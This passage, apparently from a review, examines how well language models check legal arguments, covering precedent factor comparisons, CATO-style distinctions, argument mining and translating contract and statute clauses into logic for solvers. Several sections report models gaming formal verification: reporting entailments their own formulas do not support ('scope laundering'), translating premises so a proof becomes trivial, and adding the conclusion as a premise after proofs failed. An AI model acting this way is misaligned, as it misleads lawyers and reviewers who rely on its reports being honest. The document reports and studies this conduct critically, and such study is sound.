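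A fact check would therefore have caught many of these arguments, but only if it was strict. An argument with one invented factor among 36 is still 97.2% accurate, which is above the 95% threshold that Zhang and colleagues used to select inaccurate arguments for manual review. Yet the analogy could depend entirely on that factor.

The check for shared factors passes a precedent that has only one factor in common with the current case, even if that factor favours the other side, and none of the three tests isolates this situation. The check can also reject a precedent that is binding under the rule described earlier. In the same small example, the plaintiff won the other precedent even though both of its factors, F1 and F27, favoured the defendant. The current case has two factors for the plaintiff and none for the defendant, so the plaintiff's position is stronger. Under the rule, the precedent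 would therefore decide the current case for the plaintiff, although the two cases share no factors. Real courts rarely produce such precedents, but a program that generates cases from lists of factors can.

### Using a language model as the checker

In *Mitigating Manipulation and Enhancing Persuasion*, Zhang and Ashley (2025) used another language model agent, instead of a program, to make the comparison. After each step of the argument, a "factor analyst" counts the factors that the current case shares with the cited precedent and looks up which side won the precedent. If the count is zero or the wrong side won, the analyst must stop the argument. Otherwise, it lists any misplaced factors, an "argument polisher" suggests improvements, and the model that wrote the draft may revise it once.

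Zhang and Ashley tried this with four models on ninety sets of each type, with four to six factors per case. The table shows how often each system declined when it should have.

| Model | No shared factors, model alone | No shared factors, with the analyst | Wrong side won, with the analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 13.33% | 73.33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 26.67% | 92.22% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0% | 42.22% | 92.22% |
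| Llama-4-Maverick | 5.56% | 87.78% | 87.78% |

The analyst raised the rate for every model. Splitting the two sides between separate agents, without an analyst, had almost no effect. But the task is to check whether two short lists share an item, which a few lines of ordinary code would get right every time. The system built on GPT-4o still went ahead in 87% of the cases with no overlap. This is good evidence for leaving the comparison to a symbolic engine whenever the factors are available.

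GPT-4o dropped from 87% in the first study to 0% in the second, even though the second used smaller cases. The most likely cause is the prompt. The first study's instructions opened with an order to stop. The second study's prompt, as Zhang and Ashley print it, ended with a milder request to state clearly if no valid argument was possible for a step. The scoring also counted only the output "TERMINATE", a word that does not appear in that prompt, so a refusal worded differently may have counted as a failure.

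Worse, the sample answer in the prompt contains the error that the study measures, because it attributes F5 and F12 to a current case that has neither. Some of GPT-4o's failures were still real, since on its own it misplaced about two factors per argument on these sets. But the abstention rates in both studies reflect the prompts' wording as well as the models' ability.

Case size and answer length probably matter too. GPT-4o-mini's recall was 42% in the first study and 77% in the second, where the cases had fewer than half as many factors and answers could be twice as long.

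### Generated cases and ready-made factors

A program assembled these cases from the list of factors. No court decided them, and some of the combinations make little legal sense. In the first example above, the defendant's precedent has F5 (an agreement that did not specify what was confidential) without F4 (the agreement itself). In the third test, if the current case has twelve of the twenty-six factors and the precedents may share none of them, each precedent must draw its twelve from the remaining fourteen. The two precedents then have at least ten factors in common, although opposite sides won them, and the lists contain almost nothing that could explain the different outcomes.

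The measures also depend on GPT-4.1 reading the arguments correctly. Zhang and colleagues report only that spot checks indicated high accuracy. That is probably good enough here, because the arguments refer to factors by code and name, which leaves the extractor little to interpret. Real briefs don't include such codes. The laboratory audited labels more carefully in a 2026 study of model activations, for which Zhang and Ashley had people check 220 short passages without seeing the models' labels. Their judgments matched the models' labels on 217. But a model had written those passages too, and Zhang and Ashley name full judicial opinions as the next step. In those, the parties dispute the facts, and the relevant facts may be scattered over many pages.

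*Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the new case is still a list of factors, but each precedent is a short prose description. A language model decides whether the precedent is relevant and which of the new case's factors it contains. A program then builds a graph in which a precedent attacks a less specific one with the opposite outcome, and computes the grounded extension.

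The test used invented credit-card applications with ten possible factors. The aim was to reproduce the outcome the formal method gives when the factors are correct. The hybrid did better than a single prompt containing all the cases only when the new case had many factors. Credit applications are not legal disputes, but the result suggests that a symbolic step is most useful when there is a lot to keep track of.

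All eight models in the main study date from early 2025 or before, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on 2026 models. The failure rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a current model would fail, although the difference between checking facts and checking support does not depend on the model.

The closest test on a newer model used the three-step format for another purpose. In *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law*, Steging, van Leeuwen and Zbiegień (2026) had GPT-5-mini answer 1,250 yes-or-no questions, four-fifths of them legal. One agent argued for "yes", another argued for "no", the first rebutted, and a judge agent decided. This did not significantly improve on asking the model once. Where the two methods disagreed, the three-step answer was right 47% of the time. Steging and colleagues note that their system does not assess whether the arguments are sound,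 and they suggest adding formal argumentation to do so.

Newer models may well find shared factors reliably but still reason poorly from them. In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025), two Gemini models scored 100% on the first of three tasks with trade-secret factors, but 11% and 22% on the third.

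## Testing whether models find the differences that weaken a precedent

Any two cases differ, but most differences don't weaken one as a precedent for the other. A lawyer who cites a precedent needs to know which differences the opponent can use. In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, first released in October 2025 and published at a conference in March 2026, Li Zhang, Matthias Grabmair, Morgan Gray and Kevin Ashley tested whether language models can identify these differences. A program computed the correct answers from lists of factors and a version of CATO's hierarchy, so nobody had to grade the models' answers by hand.

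*Reasoning Symbolically About Partially Matched Cases* (Ashley and Aleven, 1997) describes how CATO used Aleven's hierarchy to teach students to emphasize or downplay a difference. Aleven did not build the hierarchy as an answer key, and Prakken notes that CATO generated debates without computing a winner. To turn the hierarchy into a test, Zhang and his co-authors had to define the exact conditions under which each move succeeds.

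### From a difference to a significant distinction

Their appendix has a simple example with two cases. In the precedent, a company sued a former employee over trade secrets and won. It had locked its facilities, restricted access and had employees sign confidentiality agreements, but had also waived the agreement. In the new case, a company that took no basic security measures sues a former employee.

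| Case | Winner | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | Plaintiff | F6 security measures | F23 waiver of confidentiality |
| New case | Undecided | None | F19 no security measures |

A *distinction* has the same meaning here as in the Bribed example. F6 is a distinction because it helped the earlier plaintiff and the new plaintiff lacks it. F19 is also a distinction because it hurts the new plaintiff and did not hurt the earlier one. F23 is not a distinction because the earlier plaintiff won despite the waiver, and the new plaintiff's case has no waiver.

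In the hierarchy, a layer of legal concerns lies between the factors and the issues. An arrow from a lower node to a higher one means that the lower node is evidence about the higher one, and each arrow is either strong or weak. A path is *strong* if every arrow in it is strong, and *weak* otherwise. In the example, all three factors lead to one concern, the plaintiff's efforts to maintain secrecy. F6 has a strong path to it, and F23 has a weak one.

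A weak path is *blocked* if another factor in the same case favours the opposite side and has a strong path to the same concern. In the precedent, F6 therefore blocks F23. A factor gives *effective support* to its side on a concern if its path is strong, or weak but not blocked. F6 gives effective support in the precedent and F19 does in the new case, but F23 does not.

The last step is to check the case that lacks the distinguishing factor. Suppose the factor gives its side effective support on some concern. If no factor in the other case gives that side effective support on the same concern, the lawyer attacking the precedent can *emphasise* the distinction. If one does, the lawyer relying on the precedent can *downplay* the distinction by citing that factor as a substitute.

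The defendant can emphasise F6, because the new plaintiff has nothing else to show that it protected its information. The defendant can also emphasise F19. The plaintiff might reply that the earlier plaintiff was also careless because it waived confidentiality, but F6 blocked that factor, so it cannot serve as a substitute.

A factor often bears on several concerns and issues, so one side may emphasise it on one of them while the other side downplays it on another. A distinction is *significant* only if a lawyer can emphasise it on at least one concern or issue and nobody can downplay it on any. F6 and F19 both meet these conditions, so the answer for this pair is {F6, F19}.

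Changing one arrow can alter that answer. If F23 had a strong path, F6 could not block it, so the plaintiff could downplay F19 and the answer would be {F6}.

### Why a missed distinction is a missing defeater

In an argument from precedent, one argues that the plaintiff should win the current case because the plaintiff in an earlier case won on factors the two cases share. A significant distinction between the cases is a reason to doubt that inference, so it is an undercutter.

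Prakken, Wyner and colleagues (2013), in *A formalisation of argumentation schemes for legal case-based reasoning in ASPIC+*, show this with two real disputes. Tony Mason, the bartender who invented Lynchburg Lemonade, cites the case of Bryce, a software company. Both plaintiffs had disclosed their information in negotiations, both had taken security measures, and both defendants knew that the information was confidential. Bryce won, so Mason should win. Three distinctions undercut the argument:

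- Others could reverse-engineer Mason's recipe. Mason answers that his product was unique, which cancels this weakness.
- The defendant in Bryce's case had signed a non-disclosure agreement. Mason answers that his security measures are a substitute.
- The defendant in Bryce's case had made an identical product (F18). Mason has no answer.

Each answer undercuts the distinction it addresses, so the first two distinctions fail. Nothing attacks the third, so it keeps Mason's argument out of the grounded extension. If F18 were missing from the graph, the program would accept the argument, so someone who cites Bryce without mentioning F18 has left out a defeater. Mason might still win on other arguments. In the actual case, a jury found for him but awarded him only a dollar.

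A significant distinction is always in the input, because it has to be a factor of one of the two cases, whereas the defeater in the insane buyer's case could be missing. The program tests every factor against the definitions and returns those that pass, along with the concern for which each one matters. A reviewer could then learn that an argument ignores F19, and that F19 counts against the plaintiff's efforts to maintain secrecy, which is more useful than a warning that the precedent looks weak.

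The program can still report a false distinction when a list of factors is incomplete. Prakken and colleagues suggest that Mason's case may also have involved identical products, and that CATO's analysis left this out because it was too obvious to mention. If so, the distinction that defeats the argument exists only because the encoding omitted a factor.

### How six models did

Zhang and his co-authors used 253 generated pairs of cases for each of three tasks, with four factors in each case. In the first task, a model lists all the distinctions; in the second, it judges the role of one given distinction; and in the third, it finds all the significant ones. The prompts contained the definitions and a worked example, and those for the last two tasks also showed the hierarchy as a text diagram. They designed the generator to produce pairs with blocked factors and possible substitutes.

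| Model | Listing all distinctions | Judging one distinction | Finding all the significant ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92.09% | 23.32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 85.77% | 21.74% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 100% | 78.66% | 33.99% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 77.08% | 22.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 64.82% | 11.46% |
| Qwen3-235B, non-thinking | 100% | 30.04% | 0% |

Every model could compare two lists. The trouble began when they had to trace paths through the hierarchy.

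Scores drop in the last column partly because the third task requires several correct judgments in a row. If a pair has four distinctions and a model's errors are independent, Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 65% per judgment, would get all four right about 18% of the time, not far from its actual 11%. GPT-5's drop is larger than this explains. It would get all four right 72% of the time, and even with eight distinctions, the most that two four-factor cases can have, it would get them all right 52% of the time, but it scored 23%.

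So something else went wrong for the stronger models. They may lose track when handling several distinctions at once, or the pairs in the third task may have been harder, since the generator tailored the pairs to each task. The second task may also have been easier than its description suggests. Zhang and his co-authors say a correct answer must get two judgments right, whether a lawyer can emphasise the distinction and whether a lawyer can downplay it. But in the prompt they print, they ask only whether the distinction is significant, which has two possible answers.

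In one of the quoted failures, gpt-oss-120b gave a wrong answer because it missed a single path. The defendant had won the precedent, and the new case had F18 (identical products), which the precedent lacked. The model listed all four distinctions correctly, but then called F18 significant because it found nothing comparable in the precedent. It had missed the precedent's F22 (invasive techniques), which has a strong path to the issue of whether the defendant used improper means, an issue F18 also supports.

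The paper's title comes from a count of *reasoning tokens*, the pieces of text that a model produces while working towards its answer. On the second task, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens when it was wrong and 3,081 when it was right. Across five models and two tasks, wrong answers used more tokens in eight of the ten comparisons, although for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the third task the difference was only 27 tokens in 15,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro used slightly fewer tokens on its wrong answers in both tasks.

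Zhang and his co-authors suspect that the models fall into unproductive loops. But hard pairs may simply take more work and also cause more mistakes. Telling these explanations apart would require long and short attempts at the same pair, which the study doesn't have. Reasoning helps overall, as the two versions of Qwen3 show, but a reviewer shouldn't take a long chain of reasoning as a sign that the answer is right.

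### Disputes over the scoring and the hierarchy

The scoring is all or nothing. A model that finds three of four significant distinctions gets zero, and so does a model that finds all four and adds a superfluous fifth. The first mistake is much more serious for a lawyer, because a missed distinction can lose the argument in court, while an extra one takes a few minutes to check. The error by gpt-oss-120b over F18 was an extra distinction. Because the study reports no partial scores, models could be missing significant distinctions much less often than the failure rates on the third task suggest.

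Exact matching is especially harsh in the appendix example. F6 and F19 record a single contrast, that one company took precautions and the other took none. An answer that listed only one of them would convey the whole contrast to a lawyer but score zero.

The prompt's wording may also have caused some errors. As printed, it allows downplaying when the other case has "alternative effective support" for the same concern, without requiring that the support favour the same side. Taken literally, this would make F19 a substitute for F6, which is absurd. The two models whose reasoning the paper quotes understood what the definition meant, so the wording probably explains few of the errors. One of the paper's worked examples mistakenly looks for a substitute in the wrong case, although this doesn't change the answer.

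A deeper problem is that somebody chose the hierarchy's links and their strengths. Prakken and colleagues point out that other hierarchies are possible and that lawyers could dispute which concern a factor belongs under. Bench-Capon changes the hierarchy by placing security measures under the value of the information as well as its secrecy, because that fits the court's reasoning in Mason's case. The new definitions also ignore how close a shared ancestor is, although this mattered in CATO.

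This matters in the same pair of cases that gpt-oss-120b got wrong. The plaintiff in the precedent had disclosed its information in a public forum (F27), while the new plaintiff had disclosed it only in negotiations with the defendant (F1). According to the answer key, F27 is not significant, because F1 also counts against the plaintiff's efforts to maintain secrecy. Most trade-secret lawyers would object, because publishing a secret normally destroys it, while telling a negotiating partner does not necessarily do so. Mason and Bryce both won after disclosing their information in negotiations.

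The answer key's treatment of F18 is open to a similar objection. In its reasoning, gpt-oss-120b noted that the precedent had no factor on whether the defendant had *used* the information, and Zhang and his co-authors do not dispute this. They count F18 as insignificant because they treat invasive techniques as a substitute for it on the issue of improper means. But how a defendant got information doesn't settle whether the defendant used it, so the answer marked wrong may be the better legal argument.

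These objections matter less for testing the models than for using the program as a legal checker. The models were given the hierarchy and only had to apply it, so a model that failed to follow a link made an error even if a lawyer would doubt that link. A lawyer who relied on the program's output, however, would also be relying on every questionable link. It would be easy to load different links, and the program would apply them just as exactly, but someone would have to defend them.

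Nobody appears to have published a rerun of this test on newer models, which would probably do much better. Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) found in *ArgGYM* that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 34.5% of formal argumentation problems without legal content, while the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 82.4%. The newer model gave a fully correct answer only 57.5% of the time when it had to identify why a claim failed and which defeaters were responsible.

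## Translating legal prose into arguments and rules

In the precedent experiments, the models received each case as a list of factors, but briefs and judgments are written in prose. Before a symbolic engine can check a prose document, someone has to identify its arguments, decide which ones attack which others, and write the rules in a formal language. If this translation is wrong, the engine computes the status of an argument that the document doesn't make.

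### Finding the arguments in a judgment

Held and Habernal (2025), in *Contemporary LLMs struggle with extracting formal legal arguments*, tested the first of these tasks on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Legal experts had marked the arguments in 373 judgments and assigned each one of fifteen types, such as applying the law to the facts, citing the court's own precedents, or distinguishing a precedent. A model has to copy one paragraph word for word, adding tags that show where each argument begins and ends and what type it is. A tagged argument counts as correct if its type is right and both ends are within 10% of the argument's length from the experts' marks.

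Held and Habernal fine-tuned three general models by training them further on examples of this task. They compared these with a version of RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model, that had been trained on legal text. Habernal and other colleagues had used that version in an earlier study. Each model's F1 score combines the share of its answers that were right with the share of the experts' arguments that it found. A perfect score is 1.

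| Model | Finding arguments | Finding and typing, common types count more | Finding and typing, all types count equally | "Distinguishing" only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, legal version | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

So the models could locate arguments but often misidentified their type. More than half of the 1,536 test arguments applied the law to the facts, and all three models scored about 0.8 on those. The averages in the fourth column are low partly because four types had only one test example each, and every model scored zero on all four.

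"Distinguishing" had only sixteen examples, so the 0.12 is a rough figure. It is still the most worrying figure for a formal check, because distinguishing a precedent is an attack. If a model labels such a passage as an ordinary citation, the graph loses an undercutter and may gain a supporting argument instead.

Giving Llama 3.3 the four preceding paragraphs raised its overall score only from 0.70 to 0.73, even though *Mining Legal Arguments in Court Decisions* (Habernal et al., 2022), which introduced the dataset, had identified missing context as a likely cause of such errors. Adding the experts' guidelines lowered the score to 0.64. When the model received the whole judgment, only about 60% of its outputs had the right format.

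These models date from 2024 or earlier. A current frontier model would almost certainly follow the format better, but may not understand the types better. In *LAMUS*, Wang, Pobbathi and Chen (2026) again found that fine-tuning clearly beat prompting, this time on US decisions with six sentence roles. Such roles can be too coarse for a formal check, which has to examine how a rule is applied. The *LAMUS* guidelines give the same label to a sentence that only states a rule and one that also applies it to the case.

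Even perfect labels are not enough to build a graph, because they don't show what each argument supports or attacks. *Legal Argument Mining*, a survey of 21 papers by Liepiņa, Galloni and colleagues, describes one dataset of EU court judgments that does mark support, rebuttal and undercutting. The survey also notes that one clause can be the conclusion of one argument and a premise of the next.

Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, built a system that converts text into an argument graph. A language model finds the statements, then the main conclusion, then whatever supports or attacks it. Optional steps merge related statements, add unstated premises and separate undercutters from other attacks. Each step can introduce errors. The system also does not allow cycles in the graph, which is a problem for legal disputes in particular.

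In the earlier example, the buyer's contract depends on two psychiatrists' reports of equal weight. B (she was insane) attacks A (the contract binds her), while B and C′ (she was sane) attack each other. Removing the cycle means dropping one of the arrows between the reports. If the arrow from B to C′ is dropped, nothing attacks C′, and the grounded extension becomes {C′, A} instead of the empty set. An evenly balanced dispute then looks like a clear win for the seller. No claim can be blocked in a finite attack graph without cycles, because every argument in it is either accepted or defeated.

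### Checking the graph with a second model

Many systems have a second language model review the graph that the first one produced. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, measured what this review adds. They took complete human-annotated graphs of 112 short, non-legal argumentative texts and converted them into a format modelled on Carneades. They then made damaged copies, each with one defect: a missing required field, a duplicate identifier, a link to something that didn't exist, or arguments that supported each other in a circle. Gemini 3.7 Flash reviewed the 404 damaged graphs and the 112 originals three times each.

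The second model flagged 93% of the missing fields and 97% of the circles in all three runs, and never missed the other two defects. But it objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and its verdict changed between identical runs for 6% of the correct graphs. A short program finds all four defects every time, without false alarms, in about a millisecond, while the model took almost three seconds.

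Some of the false objections arose because the model read an exception, which blocks an argument, as a premise that supports it. The model objected to 8 of the 58 graphs with exceptions (13.8%) and 3 of the 54 without (5.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The misreading is still serious in law, where so much depends on exceptions.

Unlike these four defects, the most important translation errors leave the graph well formed. If a translator forgets the buyer's insanity or draws an arrow backwards, ordinary code will still accept the graph. A reviewer has to compare the graph with the text to find the error, and Bąba and Chudziak did not test how well a model does that.

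They propose a sensible division of labour in which ordinary code runs first, then a solver, and a model handles only what neither can decide. The solver stage, which they have not yet built, would flag any graph whose main claim does not survive. This could backfire when the purpose is to find bad arguments, because the claim's defeat may be the correct result. A model asked to repair the flagged graph might then remove the defeater.

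### Contract clauses in logic

The other half of translation is turning legal rules into logic. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, studied it with clauses from real non-disclosure agreements. Each clause P comes with a statement H, and there are three possible answers:

- P *entails* H if P ∧ ¬H is unsatisfiable, meaning that no situation makes both true.
- P *contradicts* H if P ∧ H is unsatisfiable.
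- Otherwise the answer is *neutral*.

The dataset's original labels reflected how a person would normally interpret a contract. Wang and colleagues applied the strict definitions and changed 109 labels, 71 of them from entailment to neutral. One clause, for example, lets the recipient use information solely for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. Most readers would conclude that the recipient may not use it for purposes other than those stated in the agreement. Strictly, that follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, and the clause doesn't say that it does.

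Five models answered these questions in several ways. In one, the model answered directly. In another, it translated the clause and the statement into first-order logic, and the solver Z3 computed the answer. In a third, the model made the same translation but then gave the answer itself, as though it had run the solver. Comparing the last two measures faithfulness, because the formulas are the same and any disagreement must come from the model's own reasoning.

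All five models were more accurate when they reported the answer themselves than when Z3 computed it from their formulas. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of them, scored 83.0% on its own reports and 74.5% with Z3. The gap shows that the models were not following their own formulas. They often reported an entailment or a contradiction when Z3, given those formulas, returned "neutral". Wang and colleagues call this *scope laundering*. It happened in 15.3% of cases for gpt-oss-120b and 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. Excluding the cases in which Qwen's code was invalid lowers its figure to 28.6%. Someone who asks a single model to formalise an argument and verify it may therefore receive an informal opinion that looks like a proof.

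Running the solver also changed which mistakes occurred. The table gives percentages of all examples, comparing direct answers with Z3's.

| Model | Wrongly found entailment: direct | Wrongly found entailment: Z3 | Missed entailment: direct | Missed entailment: Z3 | No usable code for Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.4 | 8.2 | 6.5 | 18.1 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.1 | 1.1 | 9.8 | 21.5 | 23.6 |
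| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.9 | 12.6 | 1.3 | 14.9 | 15.6 |

(The table omits Claude and Llama 3.1 8B because their published solver errors do not add up to their overall error rates.)

Direct answers tended to accept invalid inferences, while the solver rejected valid ones because the formulas often lacked an assumption that the inference needed. The solver's mistakes are preferable for checking legal arguments, because a lawyer can review an argument that was wrongly flagged but has no reason to review one that passed.

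The labels are somewhat uncertain. The two annotators agreed on 81% of them and disagreed mostly about entailment versus neutral, the same distinction on which the models made most of their errors.

A translation can contain too much as well as too little, so the solver can also draw conclusions that the contract doesn't support. The models were prompted to write out the assumptions behind a contract. For a clause that required each party to return materials on request, the formal version included permissions and surviving obligations that appear nowhere in the clause.

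### Right answers from wrong encodings

Wang and colleagues scored the final answers but not the formulas. *DeonticBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning with rules, similarly accepts a generated Prolog program if it runs and its answer matches the key. Neither test can detect a wrong encoding that happens to give the right answer.

A wrong translation can easily give the right answer. In the original insanity case, C attacks B and B attacks A. If the translator draws the second arrow backwards, so that A attacks B, then nothing attacks A or C, and the grounded extension is still {A, C}. The mistake changes the result only if C is removed, for example because the psychiatrist did examine the buyer after all. The correct graph then gives {B} and the wrong one gives {A}. The merged symbol for reverse engineering also gives the right answer whenever Brack took the controller apart lawfully,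 so test cases of that kind would never reveal the problem.

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) reports a real case, from a set of 303 logic problems in everyday English, in which a model's translation assumed the conclusion it was supposed to prove. The premises give the place where someone won and the place where an event was held, and the conclusion is that the person won at that event. The conclusion follows only with an extra rule that links winning at the place to winning at the event. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise about where the person won as though it were about the event, which made it identical to the conclusion. The model wrote in its reasoning that this would "make the theorem trivial". The proof succeeded and the model answered "True", which is right if one accepts the missing rule.

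In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a model translated four statements into code. One of the resulting checks came out true whatever the facts were, so it would have given the correct result for everyone who obeyed the rule and the wrong result for anyone who broke it.

### Which errors hide a bad argument

Kim and colleagues sort translation errors by form, into mistranslation, fabrication, omission and contradiction. Sorting them by their effect on the result is more useful to someone relying on a legal check.

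| Error | Usual effect | When the effect is the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Lost premise | False alarm, because a sound step now lacks support | A bad argument passes if the lost item was an exception, an adverse fact or a condition in a rule |
| Merged concept | A bad argument passes, because proof of one thing counts as proof of another | False alarm if the merger makes an irrelevant objection apply |
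| Reversed attack | A bad argument passes, because its objection no longer touches it | False alarm if the arrow came from a reply to the objection |
| Silently supplied assumption | A bad argument passes, because the translator has filled its gap | False alarm if the assumption supports an objection |

Unfortunately, these effects correspond closely to the three faults in legal arguments. Merging concepts in translation hides a doctrinal conflation, supplying assumptions hides an unsupported inference, and losing an exception hides a missing defeater.

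If a translator writes "disclosed" and "revealed" as separate symbols, a sound argument fails because its steps no longer connect. Wang and colleagues therefore told the models to use the same symbol for expressions with the same meaning. This removes false alarms, but a model may merge two doctrines whenever it treats two legal expressions as equivalent.

### How well the remedies work

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) tested translating rules back into prose on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. A model turns a rule into logic, turns the logic back into English, and then turns that English into logic again without seeing the first version. If the Z3 solver finds the two formulas equivalent, the rule passes. If not, a model diagnoses which of the three steps went wrong, repairs it and tries again, up to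 three times.

Before repair, between 45% and 67% of the rules passed, depending on the model and the area of law. Repair raised this to between 79% and 86%. GPT-5.2 was poor at diagnosing its own errors. When Claude Opus 4.6 diagnosed them instead, GPT-5.2's formulas passed 91% of the time on traffic rules and 95% on wildlife rules.

A pass means only that the two formulas agree. One of the researchers read 25 of the original formulas without knowing the results, and judged 13 of the 14 that passed to be faithful, with a minor error in the other. But the researcher also judged 8 of the 11 failing formulas to be faithful. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a pass is better evidence that a formula is faithful than a failure is that it is unfaithful.

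The method can miss a dropped exception. Suppose the first step turns "an accepted offer binds the buyer unless she was insane" into a formula without the exception. The English version of that formula and the second formula will also lack the exception, so the rule passes. A person who compared the original sentence with the English version would notice the loss at once, without knowing any logic. A formula that keeps the exception can still fail the check. Amrollahi and colleagues found that rules with exceptions were among those that repair could not fix, because the model restated the exception in positive terms and then encoded the opposite meaning.

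How much a repair loop helps depends on the feedback the model receives. Wang and colleagues returned error messages to the models for up to three rounds, after which all of Claude's code was usable but 28.7% of Llama's was not. Error messages reveal only code that crashes, so they miss a formula that runs but leaves out a legal exception.

*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) gives models feedback about meaning. It uses a hand-built grammar of English to derive the possible readings of a sentence, and a solver to test whether the model's formula matches any of them. Models repaired 4.8% of the rejected formulas without this feedback, 22.8% with it, and 62.6% when they also saw the closest correct reading. The last figure is less impressive because the models had more or less seen the answer. The sentences came from logic benchmarks, and the system abstains when it can't analyse a sentence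 fully, which would probably happen often with statutes.

A loop can also make things worse if its goal is to make the proof succeed. Kim and colleagues had models settle on their formulas before writing the proof. In 107 of 909 runs, GPT-5 added new premises at the proof stage, usually after its first attempts had failed, and more than half of these premises were the conclusion itself. A program caught all the additions by comparing the premises before and after the proof stage. It could not catch DeepSeek-R1's errors because they were already in the first version. A model judge can miss such errors too. It overlooked a translation that turned a design *by* Max into a design that Max *adores*.

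*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) describes a prompt that takes a model through four stages, from identifying who does what in a traffic rule to writing the rule in Prolog. The model formalised 75% of the rules correctly, compared with 60% when it translated them directly.

*Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) has experts validate a model's rules and exceptions for a provision of the EU's data protection law before any program runs them. Expert review is probably the best safeguard available, and also the least measured. It can still miss errors. In the Wolfram Language study, researchers accepted three wrong translations after one to three rounds of human correction, and noticed only while preparing the paper. The faulty code ran and, like the legal arguments such checks are meant to test, read plausibly.

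### Why there is no single right encoding

Some disagreements between translators are not errors at all. One contract clause that Wang and colleagues quote forbids a party, without approval, to "publish, copy, or use the Confidential Information for their sole benefit". Do the last four words limit all three verbs or only "use"? The two readings give different rules:

- (publish ∨ copy ∨ use) ∧ sole benefit ∧ ¬approval → breach
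- (publish ∨ copy ∨ (use ∧ sole benefit)) ∧ ¬approval → breach

If an engineer copies a file for a joint project without asking, only the second rule makes this a breach. Both rules are faithful to the sentence, so comparing them with it can't show which is right. Clark and Katz cite an audit in which up to 48% of sentences had more than one legitimate reading. Their system accepts a formula that matches any legitimate reading, which is fair to the translator, but a lawyer can't use it to find out which reading a court would choose.

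Not all legal ambiguity is grammatical. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, examines a Korean rule on which companies count as small or medium-sized. When the size limits changed, a transitional provision let companies that had qualified under the old limits keep their status until 31 March 2018. It is unclear whether a company that was still too large on that date received the usual three-year grace period. Bae encoded the reading in which it did not, and compared both readings with listed companies' statements in their annual reports. The readings gave different results for 189 annual statements, of which 130 matched the encoded reading and 59 matched the other. This is decent evidence of how companies understood the provision, but it doesn't settle what the provision means.

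Bae also points out a weakness in how researchers usually grade such programs. A program can score well merely because its author and the person who wrote the answer key read the law the same way. Experts don't always agree on a reading, either. In an experiment Bae cites, legally trained people encoded parts of the Australian Copyright Act, and their versions diverged unless they had first agreed on what the key terms meant.

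A checker can handle ambiguity by running every plausible reading and reporting whether the result changes. If the argument holds under all of them, the ambiguity doesn't matter for that case. Wang and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, a similar method for unstated assumptions. A solver would find the smallest set of assumptions that would change the result from "neutral" to "entailed", and a lawyer would decide whether to accept them. For the clause about permitted uses, the lawyer would only have to decide whether the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure.

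## Two systems that leave the verdict to a symbolic engine

Once a translation exists, something has to decide the case from it. In LLM-ASPIC+ and L4L, both from 2025, a language model reads the text and a symbolic engine works out what follows. LLM-ASPIC+ uses ASPIC+ to compute which arguments survive. L4L encodes criminal statutes as constraints and runs an SMT solver, a program that tests whether a set of constraints can all hold together. (Z3, from the contract experiments, is an SMT solver.)

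### One puzzle in LLM-ASPIC+

Fang, Li and colleagues (2025) designed LLM-ASPIC+ for problems with conflicting rules. The language model matches the rules to the facts and draws conclusions from them. ASPIC+ then resolves the conflicts and returns the accepted arguments.

They tested it on BoardgameQA, a collection of artificial puzzles about animals playing a board game. Each puzzle gives some facts, rules that may conflict, preferences between the rules, and a statement to prove, disprove or leave as unknown. A legal rule and its exception conflict in the same way, though the puzzles aren't legal text.

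The puzzle below simplifies one from *Automatic Curriculum Expert Iteration for Reliable LLM Reasoning* (2024), and its Rule 5 is invented. The hummingbird has a red card. The dog stands right behind the leopard and burns the koala's warehouse. The cow learns resource management from the aardvark. Does the halibut eat the lion's food?

- Rule 1: If the dog shows the halibut its cards and the hummingbird knocks down the halibut's fortress, the halibut does not eat the lion's food.
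- Rule 2: If the hummingbird has a card in a colour of the Japanese flag, it knocks down the halibut's fortress.
- Rule 3: An animal that stands right behind the leopard and burns the koala's warehouse shows the halibut its cards.
- Rule 4: If the cow learns resource management from the aardvark, the aardvark burns the elephant's warehouse.
- Rule 5: If any animal burns the elephant's warehouse, the halibut eats the lion's food.
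- Preference: Rule 5 over Rule 1.

The model's first job is to match facts to rules. Rule 2 applies only because the Japanese flag contains red, which the puzzle doesn't mention and a symbolic engine has no way of finding out. Chaining the rules then gives two arguments:

- **A**: Rules 2 and 3 establish the two conditions of Rule 1, so the halibut does not eat the lion's food.
- **B**: Rule 4 establishes the condition of Rule 5, so the halibut eats the lion's food.

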